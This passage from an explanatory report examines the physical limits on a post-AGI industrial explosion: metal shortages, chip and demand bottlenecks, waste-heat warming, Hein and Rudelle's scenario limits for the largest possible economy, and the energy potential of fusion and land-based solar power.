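Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, run short first. Seawater contains thousands of times more iodine than reserves do, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find elsewhere, but Binder thinks designs without it should be possible. Covering all the world's land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, about as much as geologists think mines could ever produce.

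The system wears out every year, so these quantities assume that nearly all of its material is recycled each time. At 1,000 terawatts, it would contain almost 900 million tonnes of copper. If recyclers lost 5 per cent of the copper at each replacement, mines would have to supply about 44 million tonnes a year, nearly twice what they produce now. Short-lived equipment speeds up growth, but it also scatters materials faster, which was Georgescu-Roegen's concern.

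In industry as a whole, the tightest shortages are of rarer metals. Dysprosium keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, and to get enough of it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, some of it for one type of hydrogen plant. In an economy ten times the present size, each tonne of either metal would take about seven times as much mining equipment as it does now. Engineers can use weaker magnets and another type of hydrogen plant, so these shortages would make some products worse without stopping growth. The deep-sea floor holds large amounts of nickel and cobalt, though nobody had mined it commercially by 2025.

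### Chips, demand and extrapolation

A common objection to these estimates is that chip production can't double every year. The most advanced chips come from a handful of very complex factories, which depend on equipment with long delivery times. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. But even a cheap component can stop production if its suppliers can't expand. The tables group the most advanced chips with ordinary ones, and Binder accepts that this could hide such a bottleneck.

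Davidson and Hadshar expect robot production to speed up as manufacturers gain experience, with doubling times eventually falling to days or weeks. As evidence, they note that fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. They also extend past cost trends to 100 trillion robots, the number that 5 per cent of the Earth's sunlight could power if each used 100 watts. Depending on the trend, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last result is physically absurd, so such trends must break down at some point. They acknowledge that a single type of equipment that improved slowly could hold back all the others.

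Demand is a more basic problem, because somebody has to want all these machines. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a lot of unmet demand, but an economy that doubled every 14 months would grow tenfold in about four years. After that, his case relies more on competition between firms and between states, which might keep building machines to avoid falling behind. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables show only how fast industry could expand if its owners wanted it to.

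### The heat that energy use adds

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is 20 terawatts. After reflecting 30 per cent of the sunlight it intercepts, the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts:

20 ÷ 121,000 ≈ 0.017 per cent, or a sixtieth of 1 per cent

Energy use would have to grow about 60-fold to equal 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight. That would take about 140 years at 3 per cent growth a year and 29 years at 15 per cent.

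Andreas Hein and Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, use a simple climate model to convert extra heat into warming:

warming in °C = 114 × extra heat as a share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth

Heat from present energy use warms the Earth by just over a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. The table applies the formula to higher levels of energy use, assuming all the energy adds new heat.

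| Energy use | Warming from waste heat | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% | Years at 30% | Years if it doubles every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times today's | 0.8 °C | 140 | 29 | 16 | 7 |
| 380 times today's | 5 °C | 200 | 43 | 23 | 10 |

The amount of heat an industry adds to the Earth depends greatly on its energy source. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in matter. A fusion power station that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would add 100 watts of heat for every 40 watts of electricity. A solar panel on dark rock adds almost no heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the rock anyway.

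A solar panel on bright sand does add some heat because it reflects less sunlight than the sand. Suppose 200 watts of sunlight fall on a square metre of sand that reflects 35 per cent of it. Covering the sand with a panel that reflects 10 per cent increases the power absorbed by 50 watts. At 20 per cent efficiency, the panel delivers 40 watts of electricity, so it adds half as much heat as the fusion power station would for the same electricity. Hein and Rudelle leave this effect out and treat all solar power on Earth as adding no heat. Solar power from satellites would add heat because it would bring down energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

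### Hein and Rudelle's four limits

Hein and Rudelle calculated the largest economy the Earth could support, assuming that warming of more than 7 °C would stop growth. They varied the amount of greenhouse warming, the supply of renewable energy, and whether people develop fusion or satellite solar power on a large scale. The table also shows the energy use for each result and how long the economy would take to reach that size at 30 per cent growth.

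| Scenario | Energy use compared with 2017 | Largest GDP compared with 2017 | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C of greenhouse warming, few renewables, no new source | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 13 | 1 |
| 2 °C, many renewables, no new source | 6 times | 14 times | 134 | 10 |
| 5 °C, few renewables, new source | 165 times | 1,784 times | 378 | 29 |
| 2 °C, many renewables, new source | 415 times | 7,003 times | 447 | 34 |

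GDP rises much more than energy use because Hein and Rudelle assume that each doubling of energy use multiplies GDP by about 2.8, as it did between 1960 and 2015. They extend this relation for centuries, so the energy column is a better guide to physical output. If GDP grew only in proportion to energy use, as it might in an economy dominated by heavy industry, the highest limit would be about 400 times the 2017 economy instead of 7,000.

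The first two limits come from studies of how much land people would set aside for renewable energy, so they have little to do with thermodynamics. The higher estimate amounts to an average supply of about 114 terawatts, which Binder's thin panels could produce on about 2 per cent of the world's land. An economy could exceed this limit by putting solar panels on more land, though they would compete with farms, forests and cities for space.

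People could also make room for more waste heat by blocking some sunlight. Hein and Rudelle calculate that space mirrors weighing about 10 million tonnes could block 2 per cent of sunlight and roughly triple the third limit. That would allow about 55 more years of growth at 2 per cent a year, but only about four at 30 per cent.

### Boiling point in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before then. The table of waste heat supports this, showing 5 °C of warming after 43 years of such growth.

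The 15 per cent is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy the world uses. By their own figures, AI took only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.3 per cent of its energy. Even if AI's energy use kept growing by 15 per cent a year, it would take about 40 years to match the world's current energy use, and boiling point would be more than a century from now. A later simulation in their paper does treat AI separately, with other energy use growing by 2 per cent a year.

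Total energy use could still grow by 15 per cent or more if robots built factories and power stations as fast as Binder thinks possible. The demand would come mainly from heavy industry, so the past growth of data centres is poor evidence of whether energy use will grow that much.

### How large a physical economy could become

Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a possible fuel for fusion, contains 16 trillion exajoules. That is enough for about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, and equals almost 3 million years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Georgescu-Roegen had put the Earth's whole stock of resources at a few days of sunlight. If fusion of deuterium becomes practical, the heat from using the fuel will limit industry, rather than the stock of it.

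Solar power avoids most of that heat but needs land. Panels of Binder's design on a tenth of the world's land would supply about 600 terawatts, or 30 times the energy people use now. Energy use would reach that level in about 115 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or in about six years if it doubled every 14 months. Physical output could then grow only as fast as people reduced the energy used per product, and the best producers of metals such as aluminium already use only about twice the minimum energy required. Further growth in heavy industry would have to happen in space, and the factories would have to use the energy there because beaming it down would heat the Earth.
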